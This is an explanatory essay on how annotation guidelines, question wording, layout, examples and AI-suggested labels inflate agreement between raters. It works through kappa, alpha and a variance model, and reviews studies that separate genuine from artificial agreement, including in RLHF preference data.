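# How guidelines, pressure and rater selection produce agreement, and how to detect it

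## What agreement between raters measures and what it leaves out

Much of what computer systems learn about language, images and human preferences comes from people who judge examples one at a time. These people are called *raters* (or annotators, labelers or crowd workers). A rater might mark a forum comment as insulting or harmless, draw a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each comment, photograph or pair of answers is an *item*. A single judgement can be careless or eccentric, so projects often give the same item to several raters and check how often their judgements match.

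Raters may agree because detailed rules left them little choice, because they saw a suggested answer first, because dissent would have cost them money, or because the project had already dropped the people who disagreed. Researchers mostly read close agreement instead as a sign that the labels are right, or that people share the value behind them.

### From guidelines to final label

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides a labelling project into four stages: designing the task, managing raters and collecting their labels, assessing quality, and improving or finalising the result. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) describes the recommended routine in more detail.

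A company wants to find insulting comments. Its staff write *guidelines*, the instructions that define an insult and settle awkward cases such as sarcasm. A small team tests the guidelines on a sample, preferably a difficult one, and rewrites whatever caused confusion. The company then recruits and trains raters and sends them comments in batches. It may hide *gold questions* in the batches, comments whose answers it has fixed in advance, to score the raters. After each batch, the staff measure agreement. If agreement is too low, they can retrain the raters, clarify the guidelines, dismiss some raters or discard the comments they disagree on. If it is high enough, they merge the ratings of each comment into one final label, usually by majority vote. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets whose makers reported merging ratings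 with a statistical method that accounts for differences in raters' skill.

All the remedies in that loop tend to raise agreement, and the loop stops when agreement is high enough. A team can reach that level by making its raters more accurate or by making them more alike. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed aimed for high agreement. Several acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

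Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, uses labels of this kind indirectly. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a numerical score, with the answers raters picked scoring higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores determines the predicted split of opinion. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 1.4 predicts that four in five raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process discards the raters' reasons, so if they picked cautious answers because they were following the guidelines, caution earns the same reward as if they had liked it. Harvey and colleagues count choosing the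 better AI answer as annotation, though they add that agreement is not necessarily a meaningful measure when raters are asked for their preferences.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose raters A and B each judge 100 comments, answering yes for an insult and no otherwise.

| | B: yes | B: no |
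|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 40 | 10 |
| A: no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so percent agreement is 0.80. But two people who flipped coins would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of yes and no but answered without regard to the item. Here each rater says yes half the time, so both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both would say no on another 0.25. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The raters achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

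Now take a batch in which almost every comment looks like an insult.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 90 | 5 |
| A: no | 5 | 0 |

Percent agreement has gone up to 0.90. Each rater says yes 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, discuss a case with the same 95-to-5 split and defend the low kappa. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, the test is whether raters agree on the rare one. In the second table, each rater labelled five comments harmless, but they agreed on none of the five. Most of the labels could still be correct if nearly all the comments are insults, but the low kappa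 means that the raters have given no evidence that they can distinguish the two kinds.

Two other *agreement coefficients* are common. *Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of ratings that an item received. *Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement, allows for missing ratings, and can treat ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

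The cutoffs for a good value are mostly convention. On a widely used scale from Landis and Koch, 0.60 is "moderate". Alpha for the first table is also about 0.60, and Krippendorff would not draw even tentative conclusions from an alpha below 0.667. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

In these formulas, "chance" covers agreement between raters who answer without regard to the item, but not agreement caused by something that pushes both towards the same answer on the same item. For example, the raters in the first table could be given a rule that any comment with a swear word is an insult and any comment without one is harmless. If the rule left the 80 agreed comments as they were and settled the 20 disputed ones, ten as insults and ten as harmless, percent agreement and kappa would both rise to 1.00, even though neither rater had changed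 their mind about any comment.

### Reliability and validity

That example depends on an old distinction in measurement theory. Labels are *reliable* if different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same answer, and *valid* if they measure what they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity because, if raters contradict each other, either some of them are mistaken or the categories do not suit the material. Agreement does not establish validity, however, since raters can share a prejudice and all be wrong. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing a coefficient, James (2026) applies this to guidelines, which can produce high agreement by being oversimplified or biased. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education,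 describes how raters may agree closely on which pupils are engaged, yet a model trained on their labels will still systematically miss pupils who are engaged but quiet.

Teams sometimes knowingly sacrifice validity for reliability. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as repeated references to a woman's wanting sex. Because witnesses and lawyers interrupt each other, the team could not settle whether an exchange should count once or three times. To increase agreement, it decided to label longer stretches of text. Repetitions then counted only once, and the agreement score would not show that this information had been lost. The researcher pointed out that a listener who hears the same insinuation five times is likely to be more affected than one who hears it once.

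Low agreement can also mislead. Klie and colleagues note that some tasks are subjective and have no single correct label. On these tasks, disagreement between careful raters accurately reflects what people think.

### Genuine and artificial agreement

Where agreement came from is a separate question from validity, which depends on what a project set out to measure. *Genuine agreement* is the agreement that would remain if a wider set of people judged the same items independently, under neutral wording and without penalty for dissent. *Artificial agreement* is the part of the observed agreement that depends on guidelines, suggested answers, pressure, filtering or the choice of raters. The definition is counterfactual because it compares the agreement a project got with the agreement it would have got under other conditions. In the swear-word example, the step from 0.80 to 1.00 is artificial.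 Some of the original 0.80 may be too, depending on who A and B are and what was already in their guidelines.

The difference between the two is a matter of degree, because no project can meet the conditions completely. Even the question "Is this comment insulting?" steers people a little by asking about insults and not about humour. Forty rules with examples may change many more answers than a one-line definition that most people would accept. "A wider set of people" also has no natural limit. Agreement that holds when a project adds raters from another city may not hold when it adds raters from another continent.

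Whether agreement produced by guidelines is a problem also depends on what the labels are for. A company may want raters to apply its policy on insults even if they disagree with it. The literature calls this prescriptive annotation, and calls asking for raters' own views descriptive annotation. Agreement that comes from the rules is what the company wants in this case, but it becomes a problem when somebody reuses the labels as evidence of what people find insulting.

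Artificial agreement can therefore be correct. If raters are trained to tell two similar plants apart by leaf shape, their agreement will be largely artificial by this definition, and their labels will be largely correct. Genuine agreement can also be wrong, when many people independently share the same misconception. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue more radically in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, that projects manufacture "ground truth", the supposedly correct labels, through a series of choices that often stay invisible. That is a fair description of labels for insult or offence. It is less convincing for an example that Harvey and colleagues mention in passing, a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry, because that label is wrong whoever wrote the guidelines.

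### A variance model

A little algebra shows how much an agreement coefficient can reveal about all this. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, writes an observed score as a true score plus error, and defines reliability as the true score's share of the total variance; *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a compact statement of it. For raters it helps to split both parts in two. Let a numerical rating be the sum of

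- *s*, what independent people see in the item;
- *d*, what the project's design adds to every rater's view of that item;
- *u*, the rater's own view of the item, where it differs from other people's;
- *e*, noise, such as a slip or a moment of inattention.

Assume that the four are uncorrelated, and let each letter also stand for the variance of its part, meaning how much that part varies from one rating to the next. Two raters who judge the same item share *s* and *d*. They do not share *u* or *e*. The covariance of their ratings is therefore *s* + *d*, each rater's variance is the sum of all four, and

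correlation between two raters = (*s* + *d*) / (*s* + *d* + *u* + *e*)

Artstein and Poesio show that for numerical ratings Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the variance within items divided by the total variance. Here the variance within items is *u* + *e*, so with many items alpha comes to the same fraction. The arithmetic is different for yes-or-no labels, but a shared influence raises kappa for the same reason.

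The table works through five cases. Its last column shows something that no project can observe directly, the correlation between one rating and *s*.

| Case | *s* | *d* | *u* | *e* | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of a rating with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose guidelines, mixed pool | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strict rules | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| Raters with similar views | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
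| Careful raters | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Clear-cut items | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.79 |

Strict rules raise the correlation between raters from 0.25 to 0.625, but they lower each rating's correlation with *s*, what independent people see, from 0.50 to 0.35. (Real rules would probably also shrink *u*, since a rater who applies a rule sets their own view aside, and agreement would rise further.) The clear-cut items produce the same 0.625 without any effect from the design, because people see large differences between them. The coefficient reflects *s* + *d* without separating the two, and both cases have the same total variance and the same covariance between raters. Someone with only the ratings therefore could not tell the cases apart by the coefficient or by any other statistic built from those variances and covariances.

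The two middle rows have a similar problem. Selecting raters with similar views and eliminating careless mistakes both raise the correlation to 0.33, although the first removes opinions and the second removes errors. The row for similar views also makes an assumption that favours selection, which is that the remaining raters are less spread out around the same centre. If they instead lean the same way on the same items, part of the old *u* is now shared by all of them and belongs in *d*. Moving half of the old *u* into *d* gives a correlation of (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.50.

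Adding raters does not reduce *d*. Under the loose guidelines, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.625 because *u* and *e* partly cancel out, and with enough raters the average approaches *s*. Under the strict rules, the average approaches *s* + *d*, and *s* accounts for one fifth of that sum's variance. Asking the same rater twice can separate *u* from *e*, since a rater's opinion should persist while a slip should not, but it does not separate *s* from *d*.

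The model captures the design's effect only where the design treats items differently, so guidelines that made every rater one point harsher on every item would change all the labels but not the correlation. The assumption that *s* and *d* are uncorrelated is also strong. Sensible guidelines often push raters toward judgments most of them would have made anyway, and then there is no single correct way to divide the shared part between *s* and *d*.

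Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, examined the same problem with AI models as raters, using simulated data so that the true variances are known. Three models scored 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same scoring instructions and five repeat runs of each combination. Within one combination of model and wording, the runs agreed with a median alpha of 0.93. Differences between requests that held across models and wordings had a variance of 1.089. Some models and wordings scored particular requests higher or lower than others did, which added 0.278, and variation between runs added 0.108, for a total of 1.475. Repeat runs share the first two amounts, and (1.089 + 0.278) / 1.475 gives the 0.93. If only the first amount counts as signal, the figure is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. The gap between the two figures comes from *d*, which here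 is the effect of choosing one model and one prompt.

Kishore could measure that part because the simulation varied the model and the prompt. The simulation also contained a bias that every model shared, an extra reward for longer requests, which was included in the 1.089 and counted as signal. Comparing AI scores with human scores exposed this bias, which averaging over models and wordings had not done. The gap between AI and human scores grew by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of request length.

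Two human panels can also each be reliable and still disagree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the ratings that three experts and five crowd workers had given to 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles under the same instructions. On coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd workers' average 0.83, so either panel alone would have looked like a sound measurement. Yet the correlation between the two averages was 0.04, and on the other three qualities it was no higher than about 0.07. The panels were consistent about different things. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowd workers', no more than chance would produce. The source article accounted for 11 to 16% of the variance in the crowd workers'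 ratings. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the panels differed in procedure as well as in people. The experts rated twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores.

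## How wording and detailed rules raise agreement

The experts and crowd workers in Narayanan's reanalysis had the same instructions but still judged different things. But instructions can also lead people who see an item differently to give it the same label.

### From a view to a rule

Bai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *CEHA*, asked experts on the Horn of Africa to sort 500 event descriptions by type of conflict, including religious conflict. Without further guidance, the experts would have had to judge why people were fighting, and experts differ about that. The guidelines define religious conflict as violence that arises from differences in belief or practice, but they also count an event if an attacker or victim has a stated religious affiliation, even if the description gives no cause. In one example, unidentified gunmen killed a Muslim leader who had denounced the rebels and joined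 the army. An expert might attribute that killing to politics, but the guidelines class it as religious conflict because the victim was a religious leader. Experts following this rule look for a religious affiliation in the text instead of weighing causes, and two readers will usually find the same one.

Answer options narrow the choice further. The experts could tick any of four types of conflict or "other", but they had no option for a motive that the description left unclear. Scales can have the same effect. *HarmPot* (2024) uses a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how likely a social media post is to cause physical violence, and criticism of public figures scores 0. A rater who fears that such a post could get a politician attacked must still enter 0.

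After each pilot, the team adds a ruling for every kind of dispute that came up, so the rules come to cover cases that nobody foresaw. These rulings remove disputes that came from real differences of opinion as well as those that came from confusion about the task.

### A randomised test

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation and tested its effect. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

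| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's short definition described hate speech as abusive and targeting a protected group or its members. The group's low kappa shows that asking about "criteria" and supplying this definition did not produce agreement. Agreement was high only with the detailed guidelines. The control and descriptive groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed on, so the control raters were probably filling the gaps in the definition with their own opinions.

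One flaw in the comparison is that the researchers told only the prescriptive group to judge objectively and disregard their own feelings. A fourth group with that instruction and the short definition would have separated the instruction's effect from that of the guidelines. The guidelines are still the more likely cause, because a request for objectivity does not tell raters which answer the others will consider objective.

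The size of the gap should not be generalised, because earlier raters had split two to one on all 200 posts, and the researchers gave each group equal numbers of men and women, expecting this to increase disagreement. On ordinary posts, the descriptive group would probably have agreed more, so the guidelines would have had a smaller effect. Röttger and colleagues note that datasets made up of clear hate and clear non-hate can reach very high agreement with minimal guidelines. But because the groups were random and the posts identical, the difference between 0.20 and 0.78 is one of the clearest cases of artificial agreement in the literature. In the variance model, the guidelines raised *d*, the contribution of the design, and probably reduced *u*, the contribution of the raters' own views.

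### The same label for different reasons

High agreement under detailed guidelines does not show that raters followed them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of raters 200 sentences from news articles and 12 rules for judging whether a sentence is subjective or objective. One pair labelled the sentences in the usual way. The other pair recorded only which rules applied, without seeing the labels, and the researchers then converted those rules into labels.

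In the pair that recorded rules, Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.46 on the first hundred sentences and 0.58 on the second. For the rules, it was only 0.29 and 0.39. The two raters chose different rules for 115 sentences but gave the same label to 66 of them, and for 58 of those 66 they had no rule in common. An ordinary project, which records only labels, would have counted all 66 as agreement. The pair that worked in the usual way said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Four raters are enough to show that people can agree on a label while applying different rules, but too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

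In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two raters independently labelled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and agreed on 511 of them. Many projects would have reviewed only the other 489, but here one author checked all 1,000 posts against the guidelines and a second author checked the first one's proposals. They changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%) because those labels did not match their final reading of the guidelines. Some of the changes may reflect a new interpretation of the categories rather than a rater's mistake.

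### What a rise between pilots can prove

In HarmPot's first round, three raters scored about 500 posts, and alpha for the harm score was 0.25. The team then merged some overlapping categories (race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent"), added categories for the grammar of a post and clarified the guidelines. In the second round, alpha was 0.53. Bai and colleagues' experts first had to decide whether an event was relevant. Average kappa on that question also rose, from 0.31 to 0.63, after the team clarified ambiguous cases, added examples and held feedback sessions.

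Such a rise in agreement is evidence that raters now apply the categories more uniformly. If the second pilot uses new items, the rise is also evidence that the rulings carry over to items nobody has discussed. But the rise does not show whether the revision cleared up misunderstandings or overrode raters' opinions, and several other things can also raise agreement.

Merging categories can raise agreement even when the raters' answers stay the same. Suppose two raters sort 100 posts by whether they target a race, a nationality or neither. Both choose race for 20 posts, nationality for another 20 and neither for 30. On 20 posts, one rater chooses race and the other nationality, with each rater choosing race for ten. On the last ten, one chooses race and the other chooses neither, with each rater choosing race for five. They agree on 70 posts, expected agreement is 0.335, and kappa is (0.70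 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335), or 0.55. If the project merges race and nationality, the same answers match on 90 posts, expected agreement rises to 0.545, and kappa rises to 0.78. HarmPot's coefficient was for the harm score, so its merger could have affected that coefficient only indirectly.

Revising a guideline can also change the question raters answer. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) describes a project to label superficial criticisms in reviews of research papers. After a first round with low agreement, the team extended several definitions and names, so that "The paper has language errors" became "Writing Style". The new category sounds broader, so raters could agree on it and still disagree about language errors.

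Pilots are often small. In CEHA, the experts had only ten items in common in the first pilot and 20 in the second. With ten items, one changed answer moves a pair's agreement by ten percentage points and, if both answers are equally common, moves kappa by about 0.20. Averaging over several pairs helps less than it seems to, because all the pairs judge the same items. The 0.63 also excludes a rater whom the team removed for agreeing poorly with the others. In the full task, each remaining expert labelled a separate set of 125 events, so the finished labels can't be checked for disagreement.

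Practice may also explain part of a rise. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), alpha on one task rose from 0.685 to 0.731 when raters reviewed their own and one another's first answers, and it rose on the other two tasks as well. That is a much smaller change than in HarmPot or CEHA, and some of it may come from seeing another person's answer. Finally, a team that revises its guidelines until agreement is high enough will tend to stop after a pilot that scored high by chance, so scores would rise somewhat even if the revisions did nothing. Randomly assigning raters to the old or the new guidelines would remove most of these doubts.

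### Disagreement that survives revision

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that answering raters' questions and revising the guidelines ensures that the remaining disagreement reflects "genuine task difficulty" and not inconsistent readings of the rules. They collected five labels for each of 10,500 items, divided equally among seven tasks such as classifying billing queries and judging whether an image matches a text. For each task, ten professional raters first labelled about 50 items. The team then gathered the raters' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Kappa in the finished data ranged from 0.39 to 0.84.

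"Ensures" is too strong, because a pilot of 50 items can easily miss an unclear rule. If the rule affects one item in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that it won't come up in a random sample of 50 (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), yet it would affect about 15 of the 1,500 items in a task. The billing task had 31 categories, so its pilot averaged fewer than two items per category, although its raters had the highest kappa of the seven. The procedure also goes straight from one round of questions to the full task, without a second pilot to test whether raters now interpret the rules the same way.

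Ke and colleagues add that all five raters gave different answers on only about 1% of items, which they take as a sign that most items retain some consensus. But three of the seven tasks have only two or three categories, so at least two of the five raters must agree on every item in those tasks, even if they all pick at random.

Other studies find that leftover disagreement has several sources. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) examines a task in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. Raters can differ because a sentence is ambiguous or because the guidelines leave something unspecified, such as what time the sentences refer to. Both causes produce the same split in the labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters of political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, confused "negative" with "neutral"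 at a steady rate throughout. The paper treats this as real ambiguity, since criticism in such texts is often indirect. Kappa fell in later batches because confusion increased between all the labels, which the paper attributes to raters working inattentively and at different times.

In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, raters reviewed and classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment that the raters recognised as valid. This gives Ke and colleagues some support, but the result depends on sorting the disagreements first, which their procedure does not include.

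The form of the question also affects which items raters disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 students prompts with two chatbot answers each. The students scored every answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better of the two. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa, which treats near misses as smaller disagreements, of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. But the items that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the people and the items were the same, the disagreement on many items depended on how the question was asked. However, each item had only two raters, and random slips would also have reduced the overlap.

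Revision can therefore leave unclear rules in place, and it can also remove real disagreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) tried to keep strict rules without removing real disagreement. Their raters looked for arguments with unstated premises in tweets about immigration and covid. Raters had to name the pattern of argument and write out the missing step so that the conclusion followed logically, but they were free to differ about what that step was. Alpha for whether a tweet contained such an argument was 0.516. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute some of the disagreement to the difficulty of the task and some to real differences in how people read between the lines. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the full spread of labels could outperform models trained on majority votes, which suggests that the disagreement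 was not all noise.

### Question wording, answer options and layout

Raters' answers also depend on how a question is worded, an effect survey researchers have studied for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling is much like answering a survey. Respondents have to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the options on offer. Many take shortcuts. Some choose the first acceptable option, and some tend to say yes whatever the question, which is called acquiescence.

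Raters can agree because they use the same shortcut when they are unsure. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear, 30 of them insults and 30 harmless, and the other 40 could go either way. Two raters who guess at random on the unclear ones will match on about 20 of them, for 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60. If both say yes whenever they are unsure, they match on all 40 and kappa is 1.00. Statements that ask people to agree or disagree carry this risk, since agreeing is the easy answer. Yes-or-no questions carry it too, although Eckman and colleagues report that they usually work better than lists where people tick everything that applies, because people tend to tick one or two options on a list and neglect the rest.

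A "don't know" option would let raters mark those 40 comments as unclear. Some survey researchers see "don't know" as an honest answer, and others see it as an excuse not to think. There is little evidence from labelling. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of raters chose "don't know" when they could, and the distribution of labels did not change, so forcing a choice seems to have made little difference there. In another study, raters marked themselves uncertain more often on some kinds of text, which a forced choice would have hidden, and the model also did worse on those kinds.

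Survey respondents also tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially if they think they know what a word means. Longer guidelines will not raise agreement among raters who do not read them. The prescriptive group in the hate speech experiment had to click a link to see the criteria, and most of them probably did, since the group's kappa was 0.78.

Layout can change answers even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite an experiment in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3% when asked about it afterwards. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five layouts with the same definitions, and each of 3,000 tweets received three ratings per layout.

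| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

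The single screen produced the lowest share of both labels, which is consistent with survey research on tick-all lists. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They use the term *annotation sensitivity* for the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained on those labels. Models trained on the single-screen labels were slightly worse at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the other layouts.

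Alpha between the majority labels from different layouts was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of that disagreement is not due to layout, because two panels of three people would differ somewhat even with the same layout. The differences in the overall shares are stronger evidence of a layout effect, since each share is based on about 9,000 ratings from randomly assigned raters. A project that uses a single layout would not reveal this effect, because the layout's influence is part of *d* for all its raters.

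AI raters make the effect easier to isolate because they can label the same item repeatedly under every design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 designs. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs varied in whether the two questions came together, whether tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. Median kappa was 0.91 between repeat runs of one design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. As in Kishore's simulation, repeating one design made the labels look more stable than they were.

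Design affected people's ratings less than the models' in this comparison, though people and models were not given identical designs. The standard deviation of the share of tweets rated offensive was 3.3 percentage points across the five human layouts and 4.6 points across the model designs that did not ask for confidence. Asking both questions together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points, so testing a layout on AI raters cannot replace testing it on people.

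### Agreement on a policy

Many projects need detailed rules. A social media company, for example, has to treat similar posts alike, whichever moderator or model sees them. Röttger and colleagues argue that when the aim is to apply a policy, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. The agreement coefficient is then a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Written rules are also easier to criticize because anyone can read them, whereas the assumptions of raters who work without rules are hard to see.

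Repeated revision also has a practical justification. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports that language models always performed worse with guidelines written in one go than with guidelines revised over several rounds. The study's expert and crowd baselines were built with the finalised guidelines, so a model given the same guidelines should match those baselines better whether or not the rules are good.

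Somebody still has to decide whose view goes into the rules, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views can disappear at that point. The labels will not show the loss, because raters with those views will have followed the rules too. Problems also arise when a project never decides whether raters should apply a policy or give their own opinions. The tweets in both the hate speech experiment and the layout experiments came from a widely used 2017 dataset whose original raters received a short definition but also had to judge the writer's intent. Röttger and colleagues class the dataset as neither clearly descriptive nor clearly prescriptive, so agreement among those raters is hard to interpret as either compliance with a policy or shared opinion.

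With clearly prescriptive labels, the error usually comes after annotation, when someone reports the labels as opinions. The experts in CEHA labelled 82 events as religious conflicts. An aid agency can use that number as a count of events that met a published definition. But it would be wrong to report that experts attributed 82 conflicts to religion, because the guidelines required them to apply the label even where nobody knew the cause.

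## Examples, suggested answers and shared AI help

A rater who applies a rule still has to work out the answer, but projects can also show raters an answer, either as an example in the instructions or as a suggested label beside the item. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, called the *anchor*, particularly if it is plausible. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this tendency, called *anchoring*, in 1974.

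An anchor creates agreement only if raters share it. Suppose two raters independently judge 100 comments on which people are evenly split. They will match on about 50, for a kappa of 0. Suppose they instead see the same suggested answer to each comment, with half of the suggestions yes and half no, and each rater independently adopts the suggestion 60% of the time and otherwise judges as before. Both will adopt it on about 36 comments and match on all of them. They will also match on about half of the other 64, which makes 68 matches and a kappa of 0.36, or 0.6 squared. If the project drew a separate random suggestion for each rater, the suggestions would influence both raters just as much, but kappa would stay at 0. In the variance model, a shared anchor adds to *d*, the contribution of the design, while separate anchors only add noise.

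### Examples in the instructions

In 2022, most datasets for testing how well language models understood text came from crowd workers, who read a few examples and then wrote questions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, suspected that these examples caused the repetitive questions that researchers often blamed on the workers' habits. They took the original instructions for 14 datasets and looked for phrases of two or more words that recurred in the examples. They merged phrases with similar meanings or wording, called the most frequent one the dataset's dominant pattern, and then searched the finished dataset for it.

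On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions followed the dominant pattern, as did about 60% of the questions that workers wrote. One set of instructions asked for questions about the duration of events. All three of its examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a text refers to, phrases like "what is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples but nearly 60% of the questions.

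Some of these patterns would be common anyway. Many English questions begin with "what is" or "what are", so finding such openings in 84% of a set of science questions is weak evidence that the instructions caused them. Parmar and colleagues answer that datasets for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each matching that dataset's instructions. They found stronger evidence by comparing instructions with and without examples for Quoref and the dataset that included the duration questions. The dominant pattern was much less frequent when workers had seen no examples.

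These workers wrote questions instead of labelling items, so the study has no agreement coefficient. But the convergence has the same cause as in the 100 comments, and a reader of the dataset could mistake it for the way people naturally ask about a topic. It also made the models of the time look better than they were, because the test questions repeated the same patterns. Small models trained only on questions with the dominant pattern had an average F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to 56.4 against 52.4, and it was narrower still for larger models. All these models were tiny by current standards, so the gaps are weak evidence about current models, but the workers' copying does not depend on the model.

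### Suggested labels

Raters may read the examples once, but they see a suggested label on every item. These suggestions now usually come from an AI model, which labels the data first so that people only have to review and correct the labels. This is called *pre-annotation*.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested its effect on a task that often has several plausible answers. Their 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from group conversations. One dataset covered New Yorkers talking about covid and vaccination, and the other covered people in Boston discussing problems in marginalised communities before a mayoral election. Raters ticked the themes that applied to each excerpt, such as whether the speaker mentioned an employer as a factor in a health decision. The New York list had 20 such labels. Five raters labelled each of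 the 200 excerpts in each dataset.

One group worked unaided. Other groups saw labels chosen by the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a list of "suggested tags", the same list with a note that it came from AI, or the answer form with the suggested labels already highlighted. The researchers also repeated the plain-list test with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with the Boston excerpts.

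This table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that raters also chose.

| Raters who chose the label | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with pre-highlighted labels. Schroeder and colleagues describe the increase from 8% to 38% as a rise in full agreement among the five raters, but the figures cover only labels that GPT-4 had suggested. They exclude any labels that all five raters chose on their own or all five rejected. They do directly measure how far raters converged on the suggestions. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not deter them, since majorities accepted at least 81% of the labels in all three forms.

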